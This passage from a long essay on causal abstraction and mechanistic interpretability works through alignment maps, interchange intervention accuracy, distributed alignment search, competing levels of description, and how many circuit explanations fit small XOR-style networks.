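The first three rows imply that h₁ = 1 and h₃ = 0.001 stand for the same value, and the last row contradicts this. No alignment map that covers every possible value of these units can match the circuit.

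Geiger, Harding and Icard avoid the difficulty by using partial maps, which leave some states without a translation. Beckers and Halpern required each map to cover all values, according to Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues. By that standard, even this hand-built network does not implement the circuit. One can still make the narrower claim that it implements the circuit for every internal state that some input produces. That may satisfy researchers who study what a network does in normal use, but it may not satisfy those who want to know what happens when a unit fails.

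The same test can rule out an algorithm. One rival algorithm for the four-input function compares input 1 with input 3 and input 2 with input 4. Both comparisons give 1 on 0000 and 0 on 1100. In the network, however, every hidden unit is 0 on both 0000 and 1100. No rule applied to the hidden units can give different answers for identical states, so the network does not implement this algorithm, no matter how we group or redescribe those units.

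### A circuit without the second comparison

A harder case is the rival circuit with no part that compares inputs 3 and 4, which Geiger, Harding and Icard call M\*. They call the original circuit M. The two internal parts of M\* are:

- D₁ = XNOR(A₁, A₂)
- D₂ = XNOR(XNOR(A₁, A₂), XNOR(A₃, A₄)), which a single part calculates directly from the four inputs

The output C copies D₂.

M is not a constructive abstraction of M\*. D₂ is 1 for both 1111 and 1010, but inputs 3 and 4 match only in 1111, so D₂ alone cannot represent B₂. Adding D₁ would supply the missing information, but B₁ already needs D₁, and groups may not overlap.

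The two circuits match if the analyst first changes variables. A *translation* redescribes a system one-to-one, so that nobody loses any information and anyone can reverse it. For M\*, the translation is B₁ = D₁ and B₂ = XNOR(D₁, D₂):

| D₁, D₂ in M\* | B₁, B₂ after the translation | C |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 0, 0 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 0 |
| 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1 |

Each row has a different pair on the left and a different pair on the right. The new variables follow exactly the rules of M: B₁ compares inputs 1 and 2, B₂ compares inputs 3 and 4, and C compares B₁ with B₂.

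To test the claim, an analyst has to reproduce the effect of setting B₂ to a chosen value *b* in M\*, which has no B₂. The analyst does this by replacing D₂'s rule with D₂ = XNOR(XNOR(A₁, A₂), *b*). If *b* is 1, D₂ is 1 when inputs 1 and 2 match, and if *b* is 0, D₂ is 1 when they differ. Holding D₂ constant would be wrong because it would fix the output whatever the inputs are. On the input 1110, M\* normally has D₁ = 1 and D₂ = 0, so C is 0. Setting *b* to 1, which forces "inputs 3 and 4 match" to be true, changes both D₂ and C to 1. Setting B₂ to 1 in M gives the same result.

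Forcing B₁ also takes more than setting D₁, although the two always have the same value. Nothing in M\* depends on D₁, so holding it constant has no effect on the output. To force B₁ to 0, the analyst must set D₁ to 0 and also give D₂ a new rule that makes it 1 when inputs 3 and 4 differ. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues prove that a translation always provides matching operations of this kind, and that they combine like ordinary hard interventions.

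Removing D₁ from M\* would not change any of its answers, which is a good reason to doubt that M\* solves the task by comparing the results of two comparisons. Geiger, Harding and Icard treat this as a doubt about whether M explains M\* well, but they still count M\* as implementing M.

### The definition of implementation

Geiger, Harding and Icard define a system L as implementing an algorithm H if H is a constructive abstraction of some translation of L, where the translation comes from a chosen class. The analyst first redescribes the system without losing detail, then groups the new variables and discards whatever has no counterpart in the algorithm.

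Whether a system implements M depends on the class of translations allowed. If the class allows no change of variables, the ReLU network implements M and M\* does not. If it includes the translation in the table above, both implement M. M then also implements M\*, because the same formula turns B₁ and B₂ back into D₁ and D₂. Since M and M\* are equally detailed, a system does not always have to be more detailed than the algorithm it implements in this sense.

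Geiger, Harding and Icard leave open which translations are allowed. Researchers who study neural networks usually allow only linear ones, such as rotations. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that if every translation is allowed, any network implements any algorithm under fairly weak conditions.

The definition also relates one causal model to another, so to apply it to a brain or a chip, someone must first describe the physical object as a causal model. That means deciding what its variables are and what counts as changing one of them. The decisions about voltages and symbols discussed earlier are part of this step.

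### Interchange intervention accuracy

A trained network rarely matches an algorithm perfectly, so researchers measure the match with *interchange intervention accuracy* (IIA), the share of interchange interventions after which the network and the algorithm give the same output. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues define IIA relative to a probability distribution over interventions, so a score depends on which inputs researchers draw and how often. If the base and the source are always the same input, IIA reduces to ordinary accuracy on the task.

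In the ReLU network, transferring h₁ and h₂ together gives an IIA of 100% for B₁. If an analyst mistakenly assigns only h₁ to B₁, the network and the circuit agree in 176 of the 256 combinations of base and source, an IIA of about 69%. The score falls because h₁ is 1 when the first pair is 1, 0 but 0 when the pair is 0, 1, so it misses half of the cases in which the pair differs. An analyst who transferred nothing would still score 50%, because half of the sources have the same value of B₁ as the base. A score of 69% is therefore less impressive than it sounds, and researchers need to know the score of a useless mapping before they can interpret it.

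*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) describes a perfect score for all variables as a sign that every possible intervention has the same effect in the network and the algorithm. This holds only for the interventions the score covers. The ReLU network scores 100% on interchange interventions, but setting both h₁ and h₂ to 1 makes it behave differently from the circuit.

### Searching for a mapping

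Geiger, Harding and Icard wrote the ReLU network's weights by hand, so they knew where to look for each variable. In a trained network, researchers have to find the mapping. Trying every group of units quickly becomes impractical, and there may be no suitable group, because networks often spread a variable over many units that also help encode other variables.

A network with two inputs shows how this can happen. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, build one that computes AND. Its two hidden units are

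h₁ = x₁ cos 20° − x₂ sin 20° and h₂ = x₁ sin 20° + x₂ cos 20°,

and it answers "true" if h₁ + h₂ is greater than 1.8. It gives the correct answer on all four inputs. The natural proposal is that h₁ stands for the first input and h₂ for the second. Take 0, 1 as the base and 1, 1 as the source. In the AND algorithm, changing the first input from 0 to 1 gives "true". In the network, h₁ rises from −0.34 to 0.60 while h₂ stays at 0.94. The sum is 1.54, and the answer is "false".

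The proposal fails because each unit mixes both inputs. If the analyst plots h₁ and h₂ as a point on a plane and rotates the axes by 20 degrees, the new coordinates are x₁ and x₂. Transferring the first coordinate and rotating back gives h₁ = 0.60 and h₂ = 1.28. The sum is now 1.88 and the answer is "true", as the algorithm requires. Geiger, Wu and colleagues call this operation a distributed interchange intervention, and they conclude that the first test failed only because the choice of axes was arbitrary.

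Here the angle was known in advance. *Distributed alignment search* (DAS) looks for a suitable rotation when it is not. The researchers choose an algorithm, a layer of the network, and the number of dimensions that each variable may occupy. The search then repeats four steps:

1. Run the network on a base input and one or more source inputs.
2. Rotate the layer's values, replace the dimensions assigned to a variable with those from a source, and rotate back.
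3. Let the network finish its run, and compare its output with the output of the algorithm after the matching intervention.
4. Adjust the rotation slightly to reduce the difference, using gradient descent, the method by which networks themselves learn.

The network's weights stay fixed, and only the rotation changes. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) points out that the rotated space also includes dimensions for activity that doesn't affect the behaviour being studied. These play the same role as the ignored units in constructive abstraction. Researchers originally chose the number of dimensions by trial and error, but *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) introduces Boundless DAS, which learns the number along with the rotation.

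Geiger, Wu and colleagues trained a network to compare two pairs of objects, a larger version of the four-input circuit's task. DAS found a rotation with an IIA of 100% for the algorithm that makes two comparisons and then compares the results. Geiger, Harding and Icard report that grouping the units directly had not produced such a match. The 100% IIA is strong evidence that the network's internal values can play the roles of the two comparisons, which looking at its weights would not have revealed.

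A second experiment shows why a perfect score needs interpretation. Geiger, Wu and colleagues trained a language model to judge whether one sentence implies another when the two differ by a single word. They proposed an algorithm with an internal variable for whether the first word implies the second, as "dog" implies "mammal". DAS again reached 100%. Further analysis showed that the dimensions it had found could be split into two parts, each representing the identity of one word. The network had stored the two words, from which it could work out the relation, rather than the relation itself. In the network that compared pairs of objects, by contrast, the researchers could not split the values for "same" and "different" into representations of the individual objects.

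*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) adds that even with only linear maps, DAS can also produce a match by linking two normally unrelated directions in a network.

### What the wiring decides

Once an analyst has specified the algorithm, the alignment map and the interventions, the wiring determines whether the claim of implementation is true. Anyone can calculate the left side of the equation for exact transformation from the wiring and the right side from the algorithm. Two analysts who disagree can find the error by repeating the calculation. They can check every case in a small system, but in a large one they usually have to rely on a sample of interventions because their time and computing power are limited.

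The wiring also determines whether *some* mapping in a class works, but a claim that one does is harder to refute. If DAS finds a rotation that scores 100%, other researchers can test that rotation on new inputs. If DAS finds none, either no suitable rotation exists or the search missed it. A proof like the one for the ReLU network, which shows that two inputs leave every hidden unit in the same state, rules out all mappings from those units.

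## Several true levels of description, and whether one is privileged

Several descriptions of the same system can pass the test of causal abstraction. They can all be true if they differ only in how much detail they include, but they may be competing if they disagree about the intermediate steps.

### Compatible levels and rival descriptions

Suppose engineers build the four-input circuit from simpler gates. Two inputs match if both are 1 or both are 0. An XNOR gate can therefore consist of an AND gate, a NOR gate (which gives 1 only when both inputs are 0) and an OR gate that combines their outputs. The whole circuit then has nine simple gates, or 48 transistors in a common design. It has at least four correct descriptions:

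| Level | What the description includes besides the inputs |
|---|---|
| Transistors | The voltage on every line between the 48 transistors |
| Gates | The outputs of the nine gates, each 0 or 1 |
| Pair comparisons | Whether inputs 1 and 2 match, whether inputs 3 and 4 match, and the final output |
| Whole function | The final output |

An analyst moves from each level to the next by discarding detail. To get from transistors to gates, the analyst sorts the voltages into 0s and 1s and ignores the lines inside each gate. Ignoring the AND and NOR gates leaves the two comparisons and the output, and ignoring the comparisons leaves the function. Each description is a constructive abstraction of the one above it in the table.

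Geiger and colleagues give a similar example from machine learning. Stochastic gradient descent is a general method for training networks, Adam is a version with a particular schedule of updates, and a program that runs Adam also needs a specific learning rate. It can be true both that a network learned by gradient descent and that it learned by Adam.

The algorithm that compares input 1 with 3 and input 2 with 4 is not another level of this kind. It has as many variables as the original pairing but different intermediate values, and the wiring rules it out. All nine gates have the same outputs on 1010 as on 1001, but inputs 1 and 3 match only on 1010, so no rule applied to the gates' outputs can determine whether they match.

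Rival descriptions can still agree in part. After two inputs, the running scan's note is "even" exactly when inputs 1 and 2 match, and one line in the circuit carries that information. After three inputs, the note is "odd" on 0010 and "even" on 0001, but all nine gates have the same outputs in both cases. A method that reported a running scan would therefore be right about the note after two inputs and wrong about the note after three.

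Whether two descriptions compete can also depend on which translations an analyst allows. If analysts may only group parts, the circuit of three XNOR gates competes with M\*, which has no separate part for comparing inputs 3 and 4. The two no longer compete if analysts may also redescribe the parts.

We can therefore use interventions to rule out a rival pairing, but not to choose between the gate and comparison descriptions, because both are true. Anyone who calls one of these levels *the* mechanism needs another reason for choosing it.

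### Mutual manipulability

The philosopher Carl Craver proposed the criterion of *mutual manipulability* in *Explaining the Brain* (2007). Under this criterion, a part of a system belongs to the mechanism for a behaviour if changing the part's activity can change the behaviour, and changing the behaviour also changes the part's activity. Neuroscientists test the first condition by stimulating or damaging a brain region and watching for a change in performance. They test the second by giving someone a task and recording the region's activity.

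The comparison of inputs 3 and 4 meets both conditions in the circuit of XNOR gates. On the input 1110, forcing the comparison to 1 changes the answer from no to yes. Changing the input to 1111 changes the comparison from 0 to 1 and the answer from no to yes. A lamp that displayed the result of the comparison would meet only the second condition, because unplugging it would not affect the answer.

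Nothing depends on the part D₁ of M\*, just as nothing depends on the lamp, so mutual manipulability excludes D₁ from the mechanism. This supports the doubt that M\* really works by comparing two comparisons.

But the criterion does not select a single level. The AND gate inside the second comparison also meets it on 1110 and 1111, and so would many of the gate's transistors. Craver used mutual manipulability to decide which parts belong to a mechanism, and he accepted that each part may have its own mechanism.

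Michael Baumgartner and Alexander Gebharter objected in 2016 that nobody can intervene on a whole separately from its parts. Whatever changes the circuit's behaviour also changes some of its gates, so the second condition does not describe an independent manipulation. Craver, Stuart Glennan and Mark Povich avoided this problem in 2021 by redefining a component as a part that lies causally between the mechanism's input and its output. But the AND gate and the comparison both lie between the circuit's inputs and its output, so the revised definition does not determine which level is privileged either.

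### Effective information

In 2013, Erik Hoel, Larissa Albantakis and Giulio Tononi proposed a numerical criterion for comparing levels, called *effective information* (EI). EI is higher when an observer can learn more about a system's next state from its current state. They use the term *causal emergence* for cases where a coarser description has a higher EI than the detailed one.

To calculate EI, an analyst sets the system to each of its states equally often and records what follows. The score in bits is

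EI = H(next state) − H(next state, given the current state),

where H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty that equals log₂ k when there are k equally likely outcomes.

*When the map is better than the territory* (Hoel, 2016) gives an example with four states. From state 1, 2 or 3, the system moves to 1, 2 or 3 with equal probability. From state 4, it always stays at 4. If the four current states are equally likely, so are the four next states, and the uncertainty about the next state is 2 bits. Knowing the current state reduces this to log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits, if the state is 1, 2 or 3, and to zero if it is 4. The average remaining uncertainty is 1.19 bits, so the effective information (EI) is 2 − 1.19 = 0.81 bits.

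Grouping states 1, 2 and 3 together leaves two states, each of which always leads to itself. This raises EI to 1 bit. A different grouping with the same number of states does much worse:

| Description | H(next state) | H(next state, given the current state) | EI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four separate states | 2 bits | 1.19 bits | 0.81 bits |
| {1, 2, 3} and {4} | 1 bit | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| {1, 2} and {3, 4} | 1 bit | 0.92 bits | 0.08 bits |

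Noise lowers EI, but EI also falls when several states lead to the same next state, because the earlier state then makes less difference. Hoel describes a noiseless network of six AND gates that has an EI of 2.43 bits, while a coarser description of the same network has an EI of 3 bits.

*Causal emergence* was also meant to address a philosophical problem. If a system's details determine everything that happens in it, higher levels seem to have nothing left to cause. In *Causal Emergence 2.0*, Hoel (2025) answers with the example of a thermostat that reads 20°C. The exact positions of the particles in the room would be enough to predict the reading, but many other arrangements would have produced it, so the room's temperature is a better answer to what caused the reading.

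#### How the choice of weights affects the score

Critics have objected to setting every state equally often. In the four-state example, the analyst chooses state 4 a quarter of the time before grouping but half the time afterwards. If the analyst keeps the detailed description but uses the weights from after grouping, choosing state 4 half the time and each of the others a sixth of the time, EI is 1 bit at both levels, so the grouping's whole advantage in bits came from the change in weights.

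Hoel considers it reasonable for the weights to change between levels. If they had to stay the same, someone assessing how a light switch affects a bulb would have to weight each switch position by the number of atomic arrangements behind it. His 2025 version also relies less on the choice of weights. One of its measures divides EI by log₂ of the number of states, which gives a score from 0 to 1. With the same weights at both levels, the detailed description of the four-state system scores 0.5 and the grouped one scores 1. This answers the objection about changing weights, but the grouped description's remaining advantage comes entirely from dividing by a smaller number. That advantage may reflect a more economical description rather than extra causal power.

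*Emergence as the conversion of information* (2021) acknowledges a further criticism, that EI is only one measure of causation, and replies that another measure, integrated information, can also be higher at a coarser level. The 2025 theory goes further by starting from whether a cause is sufficient for its effect and whether it is necessary, two properties that, according to Hoel, underlie many measures of causation.

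#### From one best level to several

The early theory looked for the level with the highest effective information (EI). The 2025 theory instead counts the contribution of every level that improves on those below it. *Engineering Emergence* (Jansma and Hoel, 2025) extends this to all possible groupings of a system's states, of which there are 4,140 for an eight-state system. It rejects both the view that only the finest level matters and the view that no level is privileged. In one six-state system, the detailed description scores 0.63, while two groupings with the same number of states as each other score 0.13 and 0.84. In a five-state system, only five of the 52 possible descriptions make a contribution of their own. The largest comes from the natural division into a starting state, a pair that forms a cycle, and a pair of end states.

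The four-input circuit is a difficult case for this approach if the analyst treats its inputs as the cause and its final output as the effect. EI is 1 bit whether the inputs are described as sixteen patterns, as the four possible results of the two comparisons, or just as "even" and "odd". Dividing EI by log₂ of the number of cases gives scores of 0.25, 0.5 and 1, respectively. The highest score therefore goes to the description of the whole function, which leaves out every intermediate step. The rival pairing also scores 0.5, since its two comparisons determine the output equally well.

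Effective information (EI) distinguishes the rival pairings only when the analyst treats the circuit's two internal comparisons as the effect. The original pairing then has an EI of 2 bits, while pairing 1 with 3 and 2 with 4 gives 1 bit. EI can help an analyst find the right steps, but only after the analyst has decided to include the internal lines.

### Levels that predict themselves

*Software in the natural world* (Rosas, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) starts from how people understand software. (This is Bernhard Geiger, not the Atticus Geiger who works on causal abstraction.) If a program adds *a* and *b*, someone who knows their values can work out the result without knowing how individual electrons in the hardware behave.

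Rosas and colleagues define three versions of this independence:

- A level has *informational closure* if its own past predicts its future as well as the detailed past of the system does.
- It has *causal closure* if every difference in the system's detailed past that affects the level's future is visible at that level.
- It has *computational closure* if merging states in the simplest machine that predicts the detailed system produces the simplest machine that predicts the higher level.

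They prove that the first two are equivalent. For levels that group the system's current states, either implies the third, but not vice versa.

One of their examples is a ring of cells, each 0 or 1. At every step, a cell's new value is the sum, modulo 2, of its own value and its two neighbours' values. With four cells, 1000 becomes 1101. Each old value is added into three new values, and three is odd, so the number of 1s stays odd if it starts odd and even if it starts even. An observer who knows that the number is odd can therefore predict that it will stay odd without knowing which cells are 1.

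The four-cell ring also has closed levels between the cells and their parity. Adding the new values of cells 1 and 2 gives

(a₄ + a₁ + a₂) + (a₁ + a₂ + a₃) = a₃ + a₄ (modulo 2).

The new cells 1 and 2 therefore match exactly when the old cells 3 and 4 matched, and the new cells 3 and 4 match exactly when the old cells 1 and 2 did, so the results of these two comparisons swap at every step. The results of comparing cell 1 with 3 and cell 2 with 4 never change. Both pairings have closure on the ring. In the circuit they were competing claims about the steps leading to the output, but on the ring both are correct summaries of the same cells, and neither is an abstraction of the other.

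Rosas and colleagues show that a system's closed levels form a branching hierarchy. They regard this hierarchy as the blueprint of the system's organisation and do not expect any single level to be privileged. One of their larger examples is a Hopfield network, a simple model of memory whose weights store a set of patterns. The similarity of the network's current activity to each stored pattern determines the probability of every neuron's next state. An analyst can therefore follow the retrieval of a memory by tracking a few similarity scores instead of individual neurons.

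#### Objections to closure

Hoel objects that closure shows only that a description is a valid compression, not that the higher level adds anything to what the details cause. In the ring, each of the sixteen states leads to a different next state without noise, so the detailed description already has a perfect score on Hoel's measure and no grouping can improve on it. Rosas and colleagues nevertheless count parity as a level that stores one bit. They can reply that they are asking which parts of a computation can run independently of the details, whereas Hoel is asking where causal relations are strongest. A level can be useful for prediction and control even if its causal relations are no stronger than those at the level below. *Emergence* (2025), a review covering several sciences, leaves open how closure relates to novelty, another way of defining emergence.

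Rosas and colleagues acknowledge that closure can be trivial. A source of pure noise is closed, because neither its own past nor anything else helps to predict it. Two exact copies of a process would also count as two levels. They deal with both cases by comparing the predictive machines. Noise needs a machine with only one state, and the copies share the same machine.

Counting a level's past toward closure creates another difficulty. Cell 1's current value does not determine its next one, which also depends on cells 2 and 4. But the four-cell ring returns to its starting state every two steps, so the cell's next value is always the same as its previous one, and the cell has closure by the definition above. The same happens in any finite system with no noise or outside input, because it eventually repeats itself. A stricter condition would require the current value alone to determine the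 next. Parity and the pairs of comparisons meet that condition, but cell 1 does not.

*Generalized Emergence through Coarse-Graining* (2026) gives two requirements for a usable coarse description. It must be closed, and the coarse state must predict the detailed state to a chosen accuracy. In the four-state example, the grouping {1, 2, 3} and {4} meets the first requirement perfectly. But an observer who knows the system is in the first group cannot tell from that alone which of its three detailed states the system is in. Whether this uncertainty matters depends on what the description is for.

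### Levels suited to questions

Explanatory pluralists conclude that no level is the mechanism for every purpose. Geiger and colleagues, citing the philosopher Angela Potochnik (2017), hold that what makes an explanation good depends on its users' goals, interests and background knowledge. An engineer with a circuit whose output is stuck at 0 needs to know about transistors. A psychologist who wants to know how the circuit recognises matching relations needs the two comparisons, and a designer who wants to detect a flipped bit may need only the function.

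Jansma and Hoel object that this kind of relativism cannot explain why some levels describe a system so much better than others. Their scores of 0.13 and 0.84 do show that many groupings are poor, but pluralists can accept this. They need to claim only that more than one good description remains and that the choice among them depends on the question. The four-input circuit supports the pluralists, since parts from several levels satisfy mutual manipulability and EI in bits is the same for three descriptions of the inputs.

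A different objection concerns how the levels fit together. Coward (2024) argues in *Hierarchies of description enable understanding of cognitive phenomena* that engineers understand computers because they can translate between levels. He contrasts this with the suggestion that neuroscientists may have to accept models at different levels with no clear relation between them. Someone who knew that a chip adds and had a list of its transistors would still not understand how the transistors add. Pluralists can require such translations without privileging any level. The requirement also keeps them from accepting a false description of the circuit, such as the rival pairing, just because it answers a question that interests a psychologist.

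### Judging a finding at another level

These distinctions affect how researchers should judge a method of analysis. Suppose they test several methods on the circuit of nine simple gates, and their reference description is "compare 1 with 2, compare 3 with 4, then compare the results". The methods return the following:

| Finding | Relation to the reference description | True of the circuit? |
|---|---|---|
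| A list of the nine gates and their connections | More detailed | Yes |
| "The output is 1 when the number of ones is even" | Less detailed | Yes |
| "One part checks whether inputs 1 and 2 match" | Covers only part of it | Yes |
| "It compares 1 with 3 and 2 with 4" | Equally detailed, with different steps | No |

If researchers accept only an exact match with the reference description, they will mark all four findings wrong, although only the last is false. A fairer procedure is to check whether either the finding or the reference description is an abstraction of the other. If neither is, they need to test the finding on the circuit itself, because two true descriptions can divide a system differently, as the two pairings on the ring do.

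A true finding may still not be enough. "The output is 1 when the number of ones is even" is true of every circuit that computes this function, including one that uses a running scan, so it is no evidence that the method can discover intermediate steps. The list of nine gates includes those steps, but researchers still have to find the comparisons themselves. Researchers should therefore decide before the test how much detail a finding needs, and record a true but coarser answer as incomplete rather than wrong.

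## Counting every explanation that fits a small network

Researchers usually test a method by checking whether it finds one reference description. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Maxime Méloux and three colleagues at the Université Grenoble Alpes instead trained networks small enough for a computer to list every candidate explanation. They then counted how many met criteria taken from mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to reverse-engineer neural networks into algorithms people can follow.

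Their question was about *identifiability*, a term from statistics. A parameter is identifiable if enough data would single out its value. In the model y = (a + b)x, measurements of x and y fix the sum a + b, but no amount of data can determine a or b individually. An explanation of a network is identifiable if it is the only one that meets the stated criteria.

### Circuit first or algorithm first

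Researchers search for explanations in one of two orders. In the first, which the study calls "where-then-what", they look for a circuit, a subset of the network's units and connections that reproduces the behaviour on its own, and then work out what each unit does. In the second, "what-then-where", they first write down an algorithm and then look for groups of units that correspond to its variables. Distributed alignment search uses the second order.

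The main example is a network that learned XOR on two inputs. It has two hidden layers of three units each, so it has only 18 connections. The two inputs have four possible combinations of values.

| Order of search | What the researchers counted | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Circuit first | Subnetworks that reproduce XOR perfectly | 85 |
| Circuit first | Consistent logic-gate readings of each subnetwork, on average | 535.8 |
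| Algorithm first | Perfect minimal mappings for two candidate algorithms | 159 |

Multiplying the first two numbers gives about 45,500 readings. A mapping is perfect if its interchange intervention accuracy is 100%, and minimal if it includes no unnecessary units.

### How a reading qualifies

The study's appendix traces one circuit from another XOR network, which had 59 perfect circuits and 114,230 readings in all. This one circuit has 24. They arise because a unit's output is a real number, and an analyst who wants to treat the unit as a logic gate has to choose a cut-off above which the output counts as 1. One unit in the first hidden layer is a NAND gate (0 only when both inputs are 1) with the cut-off at −0.003, and a NOR gate with the cut-off at 0.321. Its values must therefore run in this order:

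| Inputs | Unit's value | Cut-off at −0.003 | Cut-off at 0.321 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | Above 0.321 | 1 | 1 |
| 0, 1 or 1, 0 | Between the cut-offs | 1 | 0 |
| 1, 1 | Below −0.003 | 0 | 0 |

This is the device with three voltage ranges again, except that nobody designed it.

The choice of cut-off for one unit restricts the choices for others. A smaller network, written by hand, is enough to see how. It has two hidden units,

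u = ReLU(1.5 − x₁ − x₂) and v = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 0.5),

and it answers 1 if u + v is less than 1.25. On 0, 0 the units are 1.5 and 0, on a mixed input they are both 0.5, and on 1, 1 they are 0 and 1.5. The sums are 1.5, 1 and 1.5, so the network computes XOR. With a cut-off of 0.25, u is a NAND gate and v an OR gate. With a cut-off of 1, u is a NOR gate and v an AND gate. That makes four combinations:

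| Reading of u and v | Pair on 0, 0 | Pair on a mixed input | Pair on 1, 1 | Final gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NAND, OR | 1, 0 | 1, 1 | 0, 1 | AND |
| NOR, AND | 1, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 1 | NOR |
| NAND, AND | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | None |
| NOR, OR | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | None |

The first two combinations qualify, but the last two fail because the final gate would have to output both 0 and 1 for the same pair of inputs. Adding units and layers multiplies the number of combinations that qualify, so a circuit with a handful of units can have hundreds of readings.

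### Wider layers, more tasks

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000 as the layers grew from two units to five, and the median number of minimal mappings rose from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one minimal mapping, and none had exactly one circuit reading. Training a network on several tasks at once lowered the counts, presumably because units that serve several outputs have less room to vary. Another network, trained to recognise handwritten digits, was too large to search completely, but its final part alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

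*Characterizing Mechanistic Uniqueness and Identifiability Through Circuit Analysis*, a follow-up on small networks trained on Boolean tasks, also found many more equivalent circuits in wider layers. It tested whether training methods that encourage sparse networks would leave fewer explanations by reducing the number of active connections. Sparsity was only weakly related to uniqueness, and task complexity was a much better predictor.

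A counting argument suggests why size matters so much. The number of subsets of a network's connections grows exponentially with the number of connections, but their outputs stay within a limited range, so some very different subsets must produce nearly the same output. If the network's decision has a margin, so that a slightly different output gives the same answer, these subsets all reproduce the behaviour. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) uses this argument to prove that a task can have several faithful circuits with little overlap.

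*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a later paper from the Grenoble group, reports that the exhaustive search also found explanations in networks with random weights. (The title refers to a brain-scanning study in which a standard analysis found signs of social emotion in a dead salmon.) If a criterion accepts explanations of an untrained network, meeting it is weak evidence that training produced the mechanism described.

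### Which explanations conflict?

The Grenoble researchers describe the explanations they found as incompatible. They define an explanation as an algorithm and a location, and count two explanations separately if either differs. Whether two such explanations contradict each other depends on the claims in each.

Each of the 85 circuits is enough to produce XOR, and all 85 claims of sufficiency can be true together. They conflict only if we take "enough" to mean "the part that does it". *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a small example. A network copies its input X to two units, A and B, and outputs 1 if either is 1. Removing either A or B leaves a working circuit. If one person reported that A computes the output and another reported that B does, each could support the claim with a circuit that works perfectly, but each would leave out half of what happens.

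The readings of a circuit are different because they attribute different gates to the same units, but the gate names exaggerate the difference. In the hand-written network, swapping the labels 0 and 1 on both hidden units turns the reading NOR, AND, NOR into OR, NAND, AND. Both readings therefore describe the same algorithm, which checks that at least one input is on, checks that they are not both on, and combines the results. They disagree about which unit makes which check.

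That disagreement has testable consequences. Suppose an analyst takes u from a run on one input and v from a run on another. The network's answers are:

| | v from 0, 0 | v from a mixed input | v from 1, 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| u from 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| u from a mixed input | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| u from 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Both readings fit every ordinary run, but only one also predicts the result of every intervention. The reading NOR, AND, NOR gets all nine answers right. The reading NAND, OR, AND is right on the diagonal, where both values come from the same kind of input, and wrong in the other six cases.

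So the circuit-first search finds so many readings partly because its test is lenient. A reading qualifies if it fits the values that the units take on ordinary inputs, but causal abstraction requires more than that. The example with two hidden units suggests that many of the 45,500 readings could fail under interchange interventions, though it's hard to guess how many from such a small network.

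The 159 mappings are harder to dismiss, since they had to pass interchange interventions to be counted. But like the readings, they need not give a meaning to every unit or to every value a unit could take. Requiring that would be too strict, as it was for the ReLU network that compares two pairs. In the hand-written XOR network, u = 0, 0.6 and 1.2 all have different effects, so no two-valued variable can represent u over its whole range, and even the reading that passed every interchange test would fail. The network has two gate readings if the analyst checks only ordinary runs, one if the analyst also swaps values between runs, and none if a reading must cover every value that someone could force on the units.

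### Whether simplicity would pick one

A natural response to a long list of explanations is to choose the simplest. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, show that "simplest" has several meanings for circuits. In their toy example, six parts calculate the following values from two inputs, and the output is 1 if an odd number of the parts are 1:

| Part | v₁ | v₂ | v₃ | v₄ | v₅ | v₆ |
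|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value | x₂ | x₁ | x₁ | x₁ XOR x₂ | x₁ XOR x₂ | 0 |

Everything except v₁ cancels out, so the whole network just outputs x₂. Hadad and colleagues distinguish four grades of minimality:

- A circuit is *quasi-minimal* if removing at least one of its parts would break it. The circuit v₁ to v₅ qualifies.
- It is *locally minimal* if removing any single part would break it. The circuit v₁, v₂, v₃ qualifies, although one could still remove v₂ and v₃ together.
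- It is *subset-minimal* if no smaller circuit inside it works. The pair v₂ and v₄ qualifies.
- It is *cardinally minimal* if no working circuit anywhere in the network has fewer parts. Only v₁ qualifies.

Of the 64 possible subsets of the six parts, 16 reproduce the function. Five of these are subset-minimal, and one is the smallest. Choosing the smallest gives a single circuit, but it is a doubtful account of how the network works. Flipping v₂ alone in the full network flips the output, and an explanation that contains only v₁ cannot predict that.

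When two parts of a network do the same job, there may be no single simplest explanation. In the network with the copies A and B, the two smallest circuits are A alone and B alone. Because swapping A and B leaves the network unchanged, no preference that treats them alike can choose between them, as *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proves.

An intervention settles this case. If A is forced to 1 while the input is 0, the network outputs 1, but the explanation that contains only B predicts 0. The same test on B eliminates the explanation that contains only A, which leaves the circuit with both. A criterion called completeness also favors that circuit. According to *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), a circuit is complete if removing any group of its parts has about the same effect on the circuit as on the whole network. The circuit that contains only A is incomplete, because removing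 A leaves it with nothing that works, while the network still has B. *Evaluating Explanations* notes that faithfulness, completeness and minimality often conflict. Here, completeness conflicts with minimality, which favors a circuit with only A or only B.

Geiger and colleagues' account of causal abstraction suggests the realist reply to the whole study that a network implements a particular algorithm and researchers should keep looking until they find it. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* answers that realists have the most reason to care about identifiability, because no one can claim to have found the true algorithm until the evidence singles it out. The paper treats identifiability as a property of a task, which consists of the questions an explanation must answer, the kinds of explanation allowed, and a measure of error. The same network can have one best explanation for one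 task and thousands for another. If at least one allowed explanation answers every question correctly, adding questions can shorten the list of perfect explanations but never lengthen it.

This diagnosis seems right to me, but the difficulty then becomes choosing which questions to ask. Forcing A or B is an obvious test in the network with two copies, but in a large network a second pathway may become active only in some contexts, and researchers don't know in advance which intervention would expose it. A researcher might also decide that an explanation doesn't need to be unique if it is good enough for prediction and control.

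### Circuits with guarantees

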